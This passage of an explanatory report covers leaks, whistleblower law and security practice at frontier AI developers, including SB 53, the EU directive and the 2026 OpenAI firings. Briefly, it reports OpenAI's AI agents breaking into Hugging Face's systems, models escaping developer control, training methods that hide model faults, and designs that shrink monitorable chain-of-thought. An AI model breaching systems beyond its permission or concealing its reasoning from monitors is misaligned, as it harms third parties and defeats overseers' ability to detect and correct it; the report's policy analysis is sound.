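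In May 2018 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Staley £642,430. They found that he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance, but they did not accuse him of lacking integrity. He kept his job. New York's banking regulator fined Barclays $15 million that December. The bank had a whistleblowing policy throughout, but the whistleblower stayed anonymous because the search failed. At Larch, the head of security would need the authority to refuse an order to identify a whistleblower, and a director he could report it to.

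Hewlett-Packard's 2006 hunt for a leaker found the source but badly damaged the company. That January, the news site CNET described a private strategy meeting of Hewlett-Packard's board. Patricia Dunn, who chaired the board, had investigators look for the source. They obtained the call records of directors and nine journalists by calling phone companies and pretending to be the account holders. They also sent a CNET reporter an email from an invented insider, with a hidden tracer meant to show where she forwarded it. The company's director of ethics, a senior lawyer, supervised much of the work.

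The records pointed to George Keyworth, a director. He admitted speaking to CNET but said the company's press office had often asked him to talk to reporters. If so, his remark was close to what Pozen calls a pleak. Another director resigned in protest at the methods, and Dunn and Keyworth both left the board. The company paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case with California. Prosecutors charged Dunn, but a judge dismissed the case. Congress then made it a federal crime to obtain phone records under false pretences.

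Keyworth was hardly a whistleblower, but the journalists' call records covered all their sources, including anyone who had called to report wrongdoing at Hewlett-Packard or elsewhere.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, exposed far more than Keyworth did. Before leaving in May 2021, she photographed thousands of pages of internal research on her screen, including studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and to *The Wall Street Journal*. She then identified herself on television. Facebook complained that she had taken documents out of context but did not sue her.

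Haugen could collect so much because Facebook let staff read a lot of research outside their own projects. In October 2021 the company closed some internal discussion groups about safety and elections to people who didn't work on those subjects, and *The New York Times* soon obtained the announcement. The change would limit what a future whistleblower could take. But fewer employees would also see evidence of harm in another team's work, and the same kind of restriction had let the danger at Oak Ridge go unnoticed for so long.

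### The law depends on who hears it

In the United States, the law can protect an employee who gives information to a regulator but still allow her employer to dismiss her for giving the same information to a newspaper.

| Who hears it | Main American protection | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal investigator | State whistleblower laws, and SB 53 at frontier developers | In many states, dangers that break no law |
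| Regulator | Trade-secret immunity, SEC Rule 21F-17, SB 53 | Most lawful dangers below SB 53's threshold |
| Lawyer | Trade-secret immunity | Disclosures for any purpose except reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law |
| Journalist | Very little, apart from the right to discuss working conditions | Nearly everything else |
| Outside evaluator | None beyond what the employer permits | Anything outside that permission |

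Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets that an employee includes in a court document filed under seal. Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't may lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from that employee. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the information, and it doesn't cover reporting a danger that breaks no law, however serious.

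SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired if they discussed the interviews without its lawyers' approval. The SEC imposed the fine even though it had found nobody whom the warning had silenced. The rule protects only reports of possible securities violations, so it would cover a claim that a company had misled investors about its safety testing, but not a claim that the testing was inadequate.

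Journalists have more legal protection than their sources. Most US states have shield laws that limit when a court can make a journalist name a source, but there is no federal shield law. In 2006 a California appeals court stopped Apple from using subpoenas to find out who had told two websites about an unreleased audio device. However, shield laws don't protect a source whom the employer identifies from its own logs. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld Boeing's dismissal of two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. The auditors relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud to federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor, but the court ruled that the act doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

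No American statute makes outside evaluators protected recipients of disclosures, although they may understand a danger better than any regulator. An employee who talks to one depends entirely on what her employer has allowed. The question of what the employer had allowed also arose in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

The European rules are broader. Since 2 August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European AI Office, which enforces part of the act, has had an online reporting channel since November 2025. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. It also protects people who go public, if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent.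 It may not protect someone who reports a danger that no EU rule addresses.

### SB 53 and Larch's engineer

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the law's main whistleblower section. A covered employee may report a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules.

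Larch's engineer thought that the new method made the model's faults harder to detect. For SB 53 to protect her, she would first have to show that she was a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that a court might read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. An engineer who orders training data could easily fall outside it.

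She would also have to show that the risk was catastrophic. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A danger that would kill hundreds of people in separate accidents doesn't count. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. As LawAI points out, this excludes a cyberattack that a person tells the model to carry out, whatever its scale.

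Her best argument might be that Larch is breaking its safety commitments, rather than that it is risking a catastrophe. If Larch has over $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larch promises in the framework to test for hidden faults, and the new method makes those tests useless, it may be breaking the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports that to a government agency, whether or not SB 53 covers her.

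If Larch fired her, it would probably claim that she had opened a document she didn't need. Under SB 53, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. Larch would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court would look at how Larch had treated the other eleven people in the access log. If it had dismissed none of those who had opened the document without needing it, its explanation would look weak. The judge could also order Larch to keep her on during the case, and would have to consider whether her dismissal was deterring her colleagues from reporting when making that decision.

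The burden of proof matters because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

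The penalties for retaliation are small. California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for it, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee who sues can also win damages and legal fees. An employee may use the internal reporting channel if she acts in good faith, but LawAI notes that SB 53 forbids retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

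California's SB 53 does not protect contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Lawmakers removed them from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law also does not protect outside evaluators who report a danger or help a government inquiry. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one critic said her group had wanted broad, standard provisions, but the final version covered only certain staff and certain threats.

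A protected report may also lead to no action. LawAI argues that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if no law has been broken. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office has recognised that it needs technical help and announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

### The federal bill and other states

Congress could close several of these gaps by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at AI companies who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*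 explains that they would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

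Illinois has gone further than Congress with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act was signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates confidential channels for employees to raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm McDonald Hopkins adds in *Big tech, meet big oversight* that employers must tell staff about their rights, and that the act extends the state's existing whistleblower law to good-faith reports of violations. Individuals can't sue under the act itself, but they can under the older law. New York's general whistleblower law already protects contractors, and it covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk.

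Federal law could still displace some state whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI systems, would originally have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its two authors (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither account explains what would happen to the states' whistleblower provisions.

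### OpenAI's exit agreements and the policies that followed

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could silence people after they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year, had to promise never to disparage the company or give up nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign. After the press reported the terms that May, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's earned shares and released most former staff from the non-disparagement clause. Such a clause can stop people from criticising a company even when they reveal no secrets, so the need to protect technology can't really justify it.

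In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over safety concerns and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after those channels failed. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

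The next month, lawyers for unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had broken Rule 21F-17 by discouraging staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC has announced no penalty.

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had published a narrower commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. It promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of those rules and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly.

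Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report don't receive it, but their closest colleagues do and may recognise the author from a detail. In late January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. It could confirm enough computing for only one other company, xAI, whose revenue was too low. Developers must tell covered staff about their rights every year or keep a notice on display, but this section of the law doesn't require them to tell the public how the channel works. Prospective employees may therefore be unable to find out whether a company's security team can read the reports.

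### What employers can reasonably keep secret

Employers have good reasons to resist a general right to disclose. Larch can't make its method secret again after an employee publishes it, even if she was wrong about the danger. She may well be wrong, because need-to-know rules limited the information she could see. If calling a regulator were enough to end an inquiry, someone selling secrets to a competitor would have a strong reason to call. The colleagues she accuses also deserve a chance to respond before the accusations become public.

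Most of these concerns are reasons to control who hears a report and how much it contains. An employee can usually report that a test failed without revealing a training method. This would have been harder for Larch's engineer, who had to explain how the method worked to show why it hid faults. A regulator could hear such an explanation in person and leave the technical details out of its files, as Larch does with its reading room.

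Going public is harder to reconcile with the employer's interests. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, wants Congress to amend the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a danger is imminent and serious. An employer could object that this lets an employee judge the danger herself, but under the EU's similar rule she needs reasonable grounds, and a court can later decide that she had none. Without an imminent danger, she normally has to go to the authorities first and wait, usually for three months, before she can talk to the press. Larch could use that time to fix the fault or show the regulator why she is mistaken.

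## What has leaked from frontier AI developers, and how have they responded?

Larch is fictional, but real AI developers have had most of the kinds of leak it has to prepare for. The thirteen cases below became public between 2023 and 2026. Only one has led to a criminal conviction, and several rely on the account of a company that had just fired or sued someone.

| Date | Developer and material | Route | Proved or alleged | Outcome |
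|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to December 2023 | Google: designs for AI chips and supercomputers | An engineer uploaded files to a personal account | A jury found theft of trade secrets; a judge rejected the espionage charges | Just under a year in prison; he is appealing |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI: staff discussions of model design | A hacker got into a staff forum | Press report citing unnamed people | OpenAI told its staff but not the public |
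| March 2023 | Meta: LLaMA weights | Somebody posted a copy meant for researchers | The leak is certain, the leaker unknown | Removal requests, with little effect |
| January 2024 | Mistral: weights of an old model | A customer's employee posted them | Mistral confirmed it | Mistral asked for credit |
| April 2024 | OpenAI: unspecified information | Two researchers allegedly shared it | One of them disputes it | OpenAI fired both |
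| February 2025 | Meta: unspecified information | Staff allegedly gave it to outsiders | Meta's claim, without details | Meta fired about 20 people |
| July 2025 | xAI: files about its Grok models | An engineer allegedly copied them before leaving | Alleged | xAI sued him and OpenAI; a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: about 3,000 internal files | Accidental publication | Press report | The public learned of an unreleased model |
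| March 2026 | Anthropic: source code of Claude Code | Accidental publication | Anthropic confirmed it | Copies spread within hours |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: design of its Astra model | News article | Source unknown | Internal inquiry |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: conversations in an executive conference room | An engineer allegedly hid a recorder | He pleads not guilty | Trial set for January 2027 |
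| October 2026 | OpenAI: unspecified information | Three researchers allegedly mishandled it | Disputed | OpenAI fired all three |
| October 2026 (disclosed) | OpenAI: over 100 files | An employee who returned to Apple allegedly sent them to personal accounts | Alleged | OpenAI raised it during Apple's lawsuit |

### Weights that outsiders passed on

Both sets of weights in the table leaked from copies that the developer had given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but too many people already had copies for this to contain the leak. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

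In January 2024 a model resembling one made by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old model. He didn't say whether the watermark had identified the customer. The watermark would have been easy to check in this case, because the leaker posted the whole file where Mistral could examine it.

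OpenAI lost know-how in early 2023 to a hacker rather than an insider. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker got into a forum where staff discussed the company's latest technology and took details of its designs, but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI or the public, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The staff's forum discussions contained know-how and were easier to steal than the code.

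### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's own AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The first indictment says he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection.

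Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge at Google to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

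Google noticed a later upload in early December 2023. According to the indictment, Ding told an investigator that he had saved the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. The investigator had asked a good question but accepted a plausible answer, as had people who questioned Snowden and Ames. Google searched Ding's earlier activity only at the end of that month, about nineteen months after the first upload, when it had learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

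In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

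The judge's reason was mainly timing. To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did the relevant copying between May 2022 and April 2023. But he didn't apply to a Chinese government-backed programme for recruiting technical experts until late 2023, and the Zhisuan document dates from November of that year. Chhabria ruled that the evidence was too weak to show what Ding had intended when he took the files.

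The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentencing guidelines called for zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. By contrast, Reality Winner got more than five years for leaking one classified report. An engineer deciding whether to take a company's secrets might reasonably conclude that the criminal penalty is modest, at least if nobody can prove a link to a foreign state.

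Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States also imposed sanctions, which don't require the government to prove espionage to a jury, on five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### xAI's claims against a rival

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges that the engineer Xuechen Li copied confidential files about its Grok models in July 2025, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. It sued Li that August and OpenAI the next month. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The dismissal was "with prejudice", as Chen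 (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, notes, which means that xAI can appeal but can't bring the same claims again.

The ruling concerned OpenAI's part in the matter and did not decide whether Li took the files. A rival's involvement is much harder for a former employer to investigate. xAI could search its own laptops and servers for traces of copying, but any evidence that a rival had asked for the files or used them would mostly be on the rival's computers. Larch would have the same difficulty if its method reached a competitor through a new hire.

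### The recorder in the conference room

Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineering lead, plugged a recorder wrapped in toilet paper into the back of a television in an OpenAI meeting room around 28 September 2026. OpenAI found it two days later. He was not authorised to attend meetings in that room, and he allegedly used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and people's locations, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. A company that restricts its research files may still let every employee see when and where the people who know its secrets will discuss them.

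OpenAI said in October that it had found no evidence that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Detection within two days is very fast compared with Google's nineteen months, but other recordings may have gone unnoticed. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan's phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder. Prosecutors later said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices. Dozens of these recordings allegedly captured OpenAI meetings.

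The suspicion that Alfozan was working for Saudi Arabia has weakened since October. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A week later they said that his computer contained trade-secret material, which might or might not be incriminating for someone who worked there. Judge Alex Tse granted him bail of $1 million on 24 November. In early December prosecutors asked the court to revoke it, according to the local site Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says most, if not all, of the government's concerns will prove unfounded.

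### Two accidents at Anthropic

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its AI programming tool, on npm, a public library of software packages. Companies normally compress such code into a form that people can barely read, but Anthropic had accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed version to the original. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) explains that anyone could use this file to recover the readable code.

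A security researcher posted a link to the file that morning, and within hours developers had copied about 512,000 lines of code. They found internal codenames for models, unreleased features, and a design for the tool's memory. According to Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* (2026), the tool keeps a short index loaded and fetches details from separate files only when it needs them. A competitor could learn that idea from one sentence and use it without copying any code. The code also included an "Undercover Mode", which instructed the AI not to reveal internal Anthropic information when it contributed to public projects.

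Anthropic blamed human error for the release of Claude Code's source code and said that no customer data had leaked, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accidentally publishes Claude Code source code for anyone to find*. The leak did not include model weights either. But Anthropic had made the same mistake in February 2025, when it deleted the file and withdrew the affected version. It apparently did not change the release process that had caused the mistake.

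Days before the second source-code leak, Anthropic exposed about 3,000 internal files, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model, according to a Fortune report cited in Business Today's *'Biggest AI leak of 2026'?* (2026). An access list would not have prevented either accident, because the people who publish a company's software and announcements need access to them. An automated check that blocks any package containing a source map would have stopped the code leak and taken little effort to set up.

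### Tents, locks and delays

Developers' most visible response to leaks has been to fire people. In February 2025 Meta told The Verge that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to fire more. Reporters had recently published several accounts of Meta's internal meetings. The company didn't say what each person had shared, so some or all of the cases may not have involved AI.

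The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also put sensitive projects in compartments it called "tents". Staff developing o1, a model released in 2024, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's tent before discussing it in a shared office. One person told the newspaper that the arrangement was very tight at first, because people could see either everything or nothing. OpenAI later gave more staff access to the particular parts they needed.

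OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms. It also blocked internet connections by default, so programs on protected systems could send data only to approved destinations. That should stop an engineer from uploading files to an ordinary personal account. The same block might not have stopped Ding, because he used a Google account on a Google laptop, and Google could hardly block its own cloud service.

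The newspaper said that OpenAI sped up these changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had improperly trained the model on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek needed only access to a product that OpenAI sells, and the tents and fingerprint scanners would not have prevented the training.

It is unclear how widely OpenAI used tents. NDTV's sources said in 2026 that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, which suggests that the tents had large gaps or covered few projects. OpenAI's reported use of ChatGPT to search for leakers would also make more sense if many people could still see the same material.

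Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, mainly to protect model weights. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file of weights would take nearly twelve days to leave, which should give the company time to notice, but a ten-kilobyte description of an algorithmic insight would take a hundredth of a second. Anthropic's policy at the time also did not require these controls to withstand sophisticated insiders.

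Google DeepMind has focused more on protecting know-how. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it was delaying publication by six months for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Business Insider reported the same month that it had barred some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, by which time some of what they knew would be out of date. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce such bans. DeepMind's policies mean that Google pays people who aren't working, and that other researchers wait longer for results they could check or build on.

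### Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was at first unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the team responsible for keeping future, more capable AI systems under control.

He later said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had received a formal warning for it. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

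If his account of the document is accurate, he and the company disagreed mainly about who could decide that a document was safe to share. Researchers often send drafts to people at other institutions. An employee who removes the secrets from a draft decides for herself what counts as a secret, and the company may learn only afterwards that it disagrees.

### The events before October 2026

A similar disagreement arose two years later. Some AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. A 2025 paper with Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak as lead authors and Jasmine Wang as a co-author argued that developers should preserve this ability. By 2026 all three were working on safety at OpenAI.

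In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would reason longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss theirs with Greenblatt, and that he first removed the company's secrets.

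Korbak had a separate reason to speak to Greenblatt. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

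On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and asked to see their messages. About a week after searching the phones, OpenAI called three safety researchers to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

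### What OpenAI says

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that the inquiry had found a pattern of misconduct. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* notes that the company did not say what the information was or how they had mishandled it. OpenAI later told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

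The researchers published a letter about their dismissals on 8 October. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Their note, reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, will remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and generally keeps employment matters private.

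OpenAI later told The Wall Street Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not publicly accused the three of being The Information's source.

### What the researchers say

The three researchers each give a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post by him: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He says nobody told him which messages were at fault.

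Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and she says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately without telling anyone what it said. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to. If Wang's account is right, the company failed to remove her access after she asked.

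They sent their letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. According to Engadget, they wrote that they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with these recommendations. In a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, they also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

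### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three broke, nor has it said publicly what information was involved, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers have not published their messages to Greenblatt, the authorisation that Balesni describes, or the version of the proposal that he shared. METR declined to comment on the firings. Outsiders can therefore check hardly any of the points on which the two sides disagree.

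Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI might have authorised Balesni to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt but not to do so on Signal, and Balesni might reasonably have thought that the permission covered Signal too. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but that would not entitle him to tell METR everything. If the company had rules on these points, publishing them would reveal no trade secrets and would help outsiders judge who was right.

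The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If every leaker and half of innocent safety researchers used them, finding them on someone's phone would raise a 5% suspicion of leaking to just under 10%. They do make an investigation harder, because investigators can't use a deleted message to establish what the sender disclosed or to clear an innocent sender.

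It is also hard to know how much to infer from the fact that an inquiry into one article found violations by three outspoken people. A close search of any employee's phone, email and chats might show that they had broken some rule about handling information. If 80% of staff have broken such a rule, the chance that three people chosen for unrelated reasons all had is about 51%. But OpenAI says that the violations were serious, and it also questioned other people in the inquiry. Outsiders would have good reason to doubt its explanation if it kept some of them on despite similar conduct, and more reason to believe it if they had done nothing comparable.

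Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks OpenAI might have legitimate reasons for staying vague, since a detailed explanation could expose it to a lawsuit or reveal the information it was trying to protect. He adds that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. He also points out that OpenAI would say it supported the letter's recommendations whether or not it did. Staff therefore have to judge its support by what happens to colleagues who talk to evaluators.

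Balesni has said that part of him hopes the dismissals were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Even that explanation would do little to reassure former colleagues. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Even with full access to a company's records, an evaluator would struggle if employees were too afraid to explain them.

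### Comparing the routes

Four of the thirteen cases are thefts or alleged thefts by insiders, including the hidden recorder. Two are leaks to the press or other outsiders (the Astra article and Meta's dismissals), two are accidents, two are disputes over whether researchers shared too much, and two involve an outside recipient who passed on weights. The last is the hack of OpenAI's forum. The Astra article and the October dismissals may be a single case, but nobody has shown that the three researchers were the article's sources.

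These numbers are weak evidence of which route is most common. Anyone can find a file that a company has published by mistake, and whoever finds it will often announce it, so the table probably includes a large share of the serious accidents, but it may omit successful thefts. OpenAI appears in six of the cases. It may leak more than its rivals, or it may only have received more press coverage and recently been involved in a lot of litigation.

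Delays in discovery also distort the table. If other companies take as long as Google did to discover a theft, the first thefts of 2026 won't be discovered until the second half of 2027. The table counts cases rather than people, and Meta's single row covers more people than the other twelve rows combined. As with Apple's 29 leakers, neither count can give a leak rate, because none of these companies has published how many people knew each secret.

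## Which of these methods work for frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers can benefit from limiting how many people know a whole technique, giving everyone else a summary, and running a reporting channel that their security team can't read. Marked copies will help them less, because staff can explain many valuable techniques aloud. RAND's report on algorithmic insights gives the most detailed guidance, describing five levels of protection and the burden each would place on staff.

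### RAND's twenty experts

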